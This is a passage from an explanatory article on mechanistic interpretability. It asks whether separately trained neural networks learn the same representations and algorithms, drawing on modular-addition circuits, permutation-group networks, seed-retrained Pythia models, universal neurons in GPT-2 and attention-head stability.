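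This theory guarantees very little in the X-ray case. With two labels, pneumonia or not, the labels can distinguish only one dimension, the log-odds of pneumonia. In the hospital's archive, both the mark in the corner and real signs of disease contribute to those log-odds. The theory doesn't determine whether a network gives the mark its own direction, so it would not explain why five networks all did so, if they did.

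### Nearly identical predictions do not

No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

KL = average over x of Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)].

The KL divergence between two models' output distributions is zero only if the distributions are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the models' representations are nearly linear transformations of each other.

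The reason is that the KL divergence weights each label by its probability, while the equations that fix f count every label equally. A label with a probability near zero therefore hardly affects the divergence, even if the two models' probabilities for it differ by a factor of a thousand. The researchers started with a model in which the inputs of each class form a cluster near that class's output vector. They built a second model by rearranging the positions of the classes, then lengthened all the output vectors in both. As the vectors grow, both models give nearly all the probability to the same labels, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. But the clusters stay where they were, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that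 equals 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted the last layer to two dimensions so that they could plot it. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships. In a refit, it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that nearly equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, and two dimensions are very few for ten classes.

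The same paper defines a distance that does give a guarantee. For each label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The main ingredient of the distance is

√Var_x [ log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y) ],

taken for the label where it is largest. Probability no longer acts as a weight, so disagreement over an unlikely label counts in full. The complete distance also includes the corresponding quantity with inputs and labels exchanged, and small terms for differences in scale. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale where 0 means a match up to the permitted linear maps, is at most 2Mε.

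In practice this bound is loose. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. For the CIFAR-10 pair, ε was 1.55, which is too large. In a synthetic task where networks classified points in a plane by their angle, wider networks were closer under this distance and had more similar representations, with less variation between seeds. Greater width therefore seems to make networks converge more than the loss alone requires.

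A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces this distance with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the models' logits. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that are converted into probabilities. A small logit distance also guarantees similar representations. The KL divergence bounds the squared logit distance only if every probability is at least some τ > 0, and the bound is then 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

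The follow-up also shows how this can affect an interpretability finding. The researchers trained a teacher network to recognise both the class of a bird and an attribute such as the colour of its crest, then trained students to imitate the teacher's class probabilities. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified birds slightly more accurately than the teacher (0.93 against 0.91). But the accuracy of a linear classifier predicting the attribute from the last layer fell from 0.92 in the teacher to 0.06 in these students, barely above chance. In students trained to match the logits, its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.75. The attribute was therefore largely recoverable from the teacher's logits, and training on KL divergence lost it. A team looking for the teacher's crest-colour direction in a KL-trained student would probably not find it.

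### The argument that hard tasks leave few solutions

Separately trained networks often turn out alike, though these results may make that look like luck. In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed an explanation, the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more alike those networks must be. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned this principle into theorems.

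Their argument starts from the effect of ReLU in the two-neuron example. A ReLU neuron puts a kink in the next layer's activations wherever its own input crosses zero, and a linear map can neither remove the kink nor move it to other inputs. If two networks match up to a linear map both before and after a ReLU layer, their kinks must therefore occur at the same inputs, and the neurons that cause them must correspond one to one. The number of neurons that must correspond depends on the task. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and no network of that design can reach the required loss using fewer than 700 of them, at least 700 must have a counterpart in the other network.

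A further theorem covers earlier layers. If the networks agree up to a linear map at the end, and no layer contains redundant neurons, then they also agree at each earlier layer, except for a set of parameter values with probability zero under any smooth distribution. For transformers, the derivation gives matching parts inside the MLP and attention branches, but only a linear match in the residual stream, which fits the idea that its axes are arbitrary.

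The theorems are relevant only to the extent that their assumptions hold, and the weakest assumption is minimality, which means that a network has no redundant parts. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful, but they leave the question to experiments. Results from small networks give reason to doubt minimality. In the two-layer transformer of *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, two of the eight attention heads made practically no difference when removed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

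The theorem also requires the models to agree up to a linear map at the last layer, which is a demanding condition because a small KL divergence does not guarantee it. A version of the theorem covers approximate agreement, but the error can grow at every layer, and the paper does not calculate how fast it grows in standard architectures.

Another objection is that even if there are few solutions, they may not be similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, points out that a few very different solutions can leave more variety than many nearly identical ones. The kink argument avoids this objection because it is about similarity directly, but only where its assumptions hold.

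Some evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments on recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds, even as the weights became more different. When Méloux and colleagues trained their small networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but showed no clear change beyond four.

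### When a match is informative

If every network that fits the data must have some property, finding it in a second network is no evidence for a particular account of the mechanism. The match was certain whether the account is right or wrong, so its Bayes factor is 1. Suppose two language models give the same probabilities for every text, including the one about Ada Okafor. Their last layers will match up to a linear map, whether both models copy the surname with induction heads or one does it in an entirely different way. The match reflects the objective and the data, so it is useful for studying those, but it cannot help the team decide what the two heads do.

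A match between the heads themselves is more informative, because no known theorem requires it in a transformer with more components than it needs. Other arrangements could have produced the same predictions, so the team needs to explain why this one recurred. Gradient descent may find induction heads more easily than the alternatives, which would support the model-class claim. But the team still has to rule out that the match comes from a shared training setting or from a method that finds such heads in any model.

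Even if two models had identical circuits, the match would not show which interpretation of those circuits is correct. Méloux and colleagues found that each of the 85 XOR subnetworks had, on average, 536 assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the activations. An exact copy of the network would have the same subnetworks and allow the same assignments, so finding one would not make any assignment more likely to be correct.

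## Small networks whose algorithm is known

Theory can show which solutions fit the data, but not which one training will find. For a few small tasks, researchers have analysed trained networks thoroughly enough to propose the whole algorithm, so they can compare the networks' algorithms as well as their activations. The most studied task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock face, n is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

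The network has no built-in arithmetic. Each number is a token with its own learned vector, and training covers only a random part of the n² possible pairs. The network has to learn the rule to get the other pairs right. It usually memorizes the training pairs first and generalizes much later, a delay known as grokking.

### Adding on a circle

A network can solve the task by placing each number t on a circle at the angle wt, with w = 2πk/n. The whole number k is called the frequency, and it sets how often the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle. The vector for t then contains cos(wt) and sin(wt). The network combines the two inputs by adding their angles:

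cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output layer can store them as weights.

With n = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees. The number 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1. The correct answer leads by only 0.13, and with n = 113 it would lead by 0.0015. Adding a second circle with k = 5 widens the lead. Each step on that circle is 150 degrees, so the answer 1 still scores 1, but 0 and 2 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the correct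 answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, score 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the input pairs modulo 113. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five score formulas explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

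Four refits used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but seldom the same ones. No frequency occurs in more than two of the five networks. Three pairs of networks share one frequency, about as many as expected if each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available. The frequencies can differ because multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 113 preserves all the sums but turns each frequency into another. The training data don't determine which token stands for which number, so a network can use any of these frequencies, much as it can have its neurons in any order. An analyst who required matching frequencies would reject networks that differ only in how they label the numbers.

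### The same family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether the algorithm carries over to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which every element can be undone by another. Modular addition is one example, and S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, is another. The rule in S5 is to do one shuffle after another, and the order matters.

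Their proposed algorithm uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(t) is a rotation by the angle wt and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

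The team trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the expected structure in all of them, but the choice of matrices varied. Of 50 networks trained on S5 with different seeds, most used two sets of matrices, typically a one-dimensional set that records whether a shuffle is even or odd and a four-dimensional set called the standard representation. Others used more sets or different ones. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than simpler networks without attention, even though they had more parameters.

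This variation is more substantial than the variation in frequencies, because relabelling the shuffles in a way that preserves the group cannot turn one of these sets of matrices into another. The S5 networks therefore learned different solutions, rather than the same solution with different labels.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and changed the algorithm some of them learned by changing their architecture. They fixed the attention weights in these networks so that both inputs always counted equally, which prevented the networks from using attention to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. The researchers thought the earlier solution, which they named the Clock, relied on this multiplication. The networks with fixed attention still learned to add perfectly, using a method the researchers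 called the Pizza.

A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and the disc divides into narrow slices. To find the slice, the network needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily build. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, absolute values are also enough to turn the half-angle into a full one. The score is then approximately

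|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On the 12-number circle with k = 1, it is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums have the same answer. For 10 + 4, the points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A Pizza network therefore relies on other circles for pairs whose midpoint is at or near the centre of one circle.

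Zhong and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the vectors of a and b affect the logits in the same way. It was 99.37% in a network with fixed attention and 33.36% in one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is low if the correct answer's logit depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 in the fixed-attention network and 0.85 in the other. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

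They then trained networks on the same task with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. The solution switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Nanda and colleagues had already varied the seed, depth, modulus and amount of training data, and found a version of their algorithm in every network that generalized under weight decay. But they had not fixed the attention, so their replications could not show how much the result depended on attention.

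Many networks were neither clearly Clocks nor clearly Pizzas, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had clean circles in their input vectors, and in deeper ones the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the rest may be ordinary solutions that the measure missed, because the researchers looked for circles using principal components, which can mix two circles of similar size.

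### The dispute over permutation networks

The S5 networks produced a different kind of disagreement. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup of Chughtai and colleagues and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six cards. They came to a different conclusion about how such networks work. (Researchers still use this setup. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles and has to work out the other 8,640.)

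Their account is based on cosets. For example, the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form one coset. A neuron can detect whether a combined shuffle belongs to this coset without multiplying matrices. Suppose the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It also receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on whether the second shuffle moves the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2 and the second moves it from place 2 to place 1, the neuron receives −2 + 2 = 0. The total is zero only when the two places match, which is exactly when the combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1.

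A ReLU neuron is active only when its total input is positive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative totals. If either neuron is active, the combined shuffle is not in the coset, and the output layer can rule out every shuffle that is. There are 25 cosets to check, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and the results together identify the shuffle.

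The evidence looked strong. More than 99% of the neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the inputs varied almost not at all within cosets. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the remaining neurons did not change the accuracy. The team also predicted that the networks would still work if the ReLU were replaced by an absolute value, which does what both neurons in a pair do together. With this change, accuracy was 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

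Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted their account. The logits correlate with the traces, but counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. Apart from the even-or-odd case, they found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S5 and concluded that both earlier accounts were incomplete. In the standard representation, the matrices permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, each neuron compares where the first input moves one of these points with where the second input moves one of them, and a full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Such a neuron uses a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues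 had observed, and its inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Both earlier teams had described the neurons correctly but had not explained in enough detail how the neurons work together.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs. A program takes a network's weights, builds the idealized network that an account describes, and calculates how far the real network can deviate from it, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the account is good, the program can do this faster than by trying every input. Using the new account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Using the coset account, it could guarantee nothing for any of them. This does not refute the coset account, because the fault may lie in how the informal account was translated into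 a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices may have been too pessimistic. Their own account gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these networks departed from it.

All 100 networks had both of the neuron-level regularities that the earlier teams had reported. Both accounts predicted these regularities, so finding them in another network would have given a Bayes factor of about 1 between the accounts. The interventions did not settle the question either, because Wu and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true. Stander and colleagues had averaged their interventions over 128 networks, which made the effects more certain but did not make them specific to cosets.

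Differences between networks turned out to be more useful. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that the standard representation appeared much more often than another four-dimensional one. According to Wu and colleagues, the standard representation needs at least 5 points and hence 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. The other representations also appeared more often the fewer points they needed, whereas the number of dimensions does not give the correct order. Training many networks can thus help to decide between accounts that predict different patterns of variation.

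### One algorithm or several

By 2024, the case for universality looked weak even for small tasks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen the case by describing the networks more abstractly. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer lies where the cosets overlap.

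A prime modulus such as 59 has no such divisors, so McCracken and colleagues work with approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. A neuron of that frequency is active on one such run. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few frequencies are enough to single out the answer. The researchers prove that m randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

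m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this requires four frequencies, which agrees with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus a hundred times larger would need only eight. The team trained transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and networks without attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, except in a network with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers, which used every available frequency.

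This description is substantial enough to yield a prediction that could have failed. But it covers both Clocks and Pizzas because it doesn't specify how a network computes its responses, and the two were supposed to differ in that computation.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made the stronger claim that the Clock and the Pizza are the same circuit. They examined the values before the ReLU for all the neurons of one frequency. These values should form a circle if the network computes the sum of the angles in its attention layer, and fill a disc if it only adds the two vectors. In one network of each type from Zhong and colleagues' published collection, the values formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The team concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues had described it,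 does not occur naturally. In networks that join the two vectors end to end instead of adding them, the values formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

The shared disc is good evidence that attention does not do the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues attributed to it. It is weaker evidence against the original account by Nanda and colleagues, who found the sum of the angles in the activations after the ReLU. It also does not change the measured differences between the two networks. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the fixed-attention network failed completely at certain values of a − b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires that distinction.

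| What the analyst compares | Finding for modular addition | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | all add correctly | yes |
| Frequencies | vary with the seed | no |
| Effect of a − b on the correct answer's score | strong with fixed attention, weak with ordinary attention | no |
| Shape formed by one frequency's neurons before the ReLU | a disc for Clock and Pizza, a torus if the network joins the vectors | partly |
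| General strategy | overlapping approximate cosets from a few frequencies | yes, in most architectures |

Whether these networks agree thus depends on the level of description. Each level supports different predictions, so the answer is not arbitrary. Knowing the general strategy lets an analyst predict how many frequencies a network of a new size will need, but not which ones to remove to break a particular network. A claim about a class of models should therefore specify its level of description.

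Apparent disagreement can also come from the analyst's choice of coordinates. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested a completely different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artifact of analysing them with the frequencies that suit addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by these exponents turns multiplication into addition. With this ordering, the vectors of a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 involve only a few frequencies, as they do for addition.

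### Comparing interpretations without stating them

If several accounts fit the same network, it might be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way than to say how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. They define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, so that every network that fits one also fits the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if each implementation of one is within a small distance of some implementation of the other.

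Their algorithm, Congruity, never needs the interpretation itself. It does need to know which components belong to each network's circuit. It makes variants of a network by altering the components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. In each round, it checks whether the activations of network 1 are at least as close to those of one of its own variants as to those of network 2, and then does the same for network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn each set of activations into the other. If s of these checks come out in favour of a network's own variant over n rounds, the score is

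1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are interchangeable, each check is like a coin toss, s is about n, and the score is close to 1. If both networks always resemble their own variants more, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds in both directions. In simplified form, the distance D between two interpretations satisfies

(d − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + e′,

where d is the dissimilarity of the activations and L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can change them. The error terms e and e′ grow if the networks' outputs differ, or if a layer's activations and the final output do not predict each other well through linear maps. The terms κ₁ and κ₂ measure how different the implementations of each interpretation can be. For a vague interpretation they are large, and similar activations then guarantee very little. Every accurate network implements the interpretation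 "adds correctly modulo 59", whatever happens inside it. The upper bound also requires that the first network's architecture can implement the second interpretation.

The researchers first tested Congruity on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score can also reflect partial similarity. Because these networks were built to follow known algorithms, the test does not establish how well Congruity works on networks that learned their solutions in training.

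In a second study, GPT-2 and Pythia models had to finish sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Earlier circuit studies had reported that each family uses a consistent circuit of its own. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This pattern matches the earlier reports, but it could also result from the design and training data that models in a family share. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model, and the researchers could only guess why.

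The third study compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as the researchers had expected for tokens that depend mainly on grammar. Articles and prepositions, which they thought depended more on meaning, scored about average. They chose these categories by intuition, so the result is suggestive at best.

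If Congruity is reliable, it could save a lot of work, because an analysis of a small model would also hold for a large one with the same interpretation. But the analysis of the small model still has to be correct. Two S5 networks that worked in the same way could get a perfect score whether they used matrix multiplication, coset membership or the method Wu and colleagues describe.

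## Retraining the same architecture from different random starts

The networks that learned to combine shuffles had the same design and data, but those with different seeds learned different sets of matrices. Nobody can write out the whole algorithm of a language model, so researchers compare retrained versions of larger models piece by piece, looking at their predictions, neurons and attention heads.

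### What a change of seed can test

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its starting weights and often the order of its training data. Everything else stays the same, including the analyst's method. If a finding reappears in several retrained networks, it was probably not an accident of one training run, but it may still come from the training data or the method.

Retraining from a new random start is the weakest form of independence, and a failure to find the same circuit is more informative than a success. One properly retrained model without the circuit disproves the claim that this architecture always forms it when trained on this data. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If so, agreement between retrained models gives a rough upper limit on the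 agreement to expect after larger changes.

Many circuit studies skip even this test. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it also exists when the model is trained from another seed.

Even when a handful of refits all show the circuit, many other seeds may also fail to produce it. If a share q of seeds produces the circuit, the chance that n refits all show it is qⁿ. With q = 0.55, all five of five refits would show it about 5% of the time. With q = 0.94, all fifty of fifty refits would show it about as often, so fifty refits can support a much stronger claim about typical seeds than five can.

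Averages over seeds can hide exceptions too. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models trained from different seeds sometimes fall into clusters that generalize differently and use different mechanisms. If a fifth of seeds produced a second mechanism, a study with five seeds would miss it about a third of the time.

### How alike repeated training runs are

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a public collection of retrained GPT-style models for studying this. They trained five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Including the original runs, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 saved checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and how the software shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences, so these runs differ slightly more than they would if only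 the starting weights changed.

Overall performance hardly depended on the seed. Of the fifty runs, only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the output distributions of the 410M runs and found the same two outliers. If a circuit were missing from either of those two runs, that would be weak evidence about normal training.

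Answers to individual questions varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options per question and the runs choose each option equally often, that means the same answer on about 63% of questions.

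Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models answered barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that all the runs were giving the same wrong default answers. This early agreement probably reflected a shared crude strategy, and it fell as the models improved.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the models' full output distributions. They calculated the average KL divergence between five seeds of each model size. The seeds became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although every model's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as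 they had started. For rare tokens, the seeds ended further apart than at initialization.

Models of these sizes therefore compute noticeably different functions when retrained from different random starts. One theorem says that if two models make identical predictions, their last layers are the same up to a linear map, but it does not apply here because the predictions differ. An analyst also cannot assume that two retrained models perform the same computation and differ only in how it is arranged.

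Models retrained from different random starts still represent much the same linguistic information. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' activations, and these classifiers worked about equally well across seeds. This is evidence that the models encode the same properties, but not that they compute them with the same kinds of components.

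### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same neurons appear in models trained from different random starts. They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, all trained by other researchers, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four versions of that model whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

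With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other refits with random mixtures of those neurons, which is approximately a random rotation. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱ_i = average over refits m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ(i, j′) ],

where ρ is the correlation, j runs over the neurons of refit m, and j′ runs over the random mixtures. They called a neuron universal if ϱ_i was above 0.5.

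In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the refits of GPT-2 small, found that 11.3% of neurons passed with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

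The low share does not mean that refits have few features in common. Because the baseline consists of mixtures of trained neurons, the measure tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer. A feature that each refit spreads over several neurons would not pass. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the single neuron is the wrong unit for studying most of what a model does. (Using SAE latents instead brings in a second seed, since *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) both report that some latents change when only the SAE is retrained.)

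Later refits added little to the first, because a neuron with a good match in one refit usually had a good match in all of them. For a typical neuron, the best-match correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most similar refit than in the least similar one.

Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have neurons that respond most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. Matches between single-token neurons are unsurprising, because all the refits use the same tokenizer and a neuron in the first two layers can detect a token from little more than that token's own vector. The recurrence of a neuron for medical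 text is more informative, because many different tokens have to activate it.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the model's output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five training runs of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The five models therefore share this overall pattern even though few of their neurons match one to one.

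Two other roles have more indirect effects. Entropy neurons barely change which tokens rank highest, but they increase the scale of the final normalization, which makes the model less certain. Attention deactivation neurons effectively switch a head off by pushing its attention towards the first token, from which it copies almost nothing. The researchers tested both roles by intervening on particular neurons. For the entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium, they compared the effect with that of 20 randomly chosen neurons. These interventions are better evidence for what those neurons do than any number of matching neurons in other models.

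Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter more than others. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-2 small hardly needs 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without further checks. Universal neurons in the first layer also had a far larger effect than those in later layers, so the result may have more to do with how GPT-2 processes tokens in its first layer than with universality.

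### The stability of attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues had five refits per model, while Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 networks. They trained each of 24 configurations 50 times, covering every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLPs (with or without) and optimizer (Adam or AdamW). They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each optimizer.

They compared heads by their attention patterns on 100 short prompts. Written out as one long vector, a head's attention weights can be compared with another head's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. The stability of head i in a chosen refit m is

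S_i = 1/(N−1) · Σ_(n≠m) max_j [ (1/P) · Σ_p cos(A_i(p), A_j(p)) ],

where N is the number of refits, P the number of prompts and A_i(p) the head's pattern on prompt p. The index j runs over the heads in the same layer of refit n. This handles the arbitrary numbering of heads, but it does not require one-to-one matches, so several heads in one refit can have the same best match in another.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the end. In the other 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was also one of the middle layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, though matches from neighbouring layers were more common in the middle of the network.

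AdamW made heads clearly more stable in all the attention-only models and in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with MLPs. It made little difference in shallow models with MLPs, and it barely changed prediction quality. Bali and colleagues suspected that growing weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable. They report this correlation for each of the 26 configurations, but in the eight with only two layers it has to be 1 or −1, since any two points lie on a line. The other 18 correlations are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

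Stability also fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to tokens interacting in more varied ways in longer prompts.

### A stability score without a chance level

It is hard to say how good a stability of 0.70 is, because Bali and colleagues give no chance level for matched heads. Attention weights are never negative, and each token's weights add up to 1, so even very different heads get a positive score. The first token can attend only to itself, which makes all heads agree there. The similarity of some idealized heads can be calculated directly:

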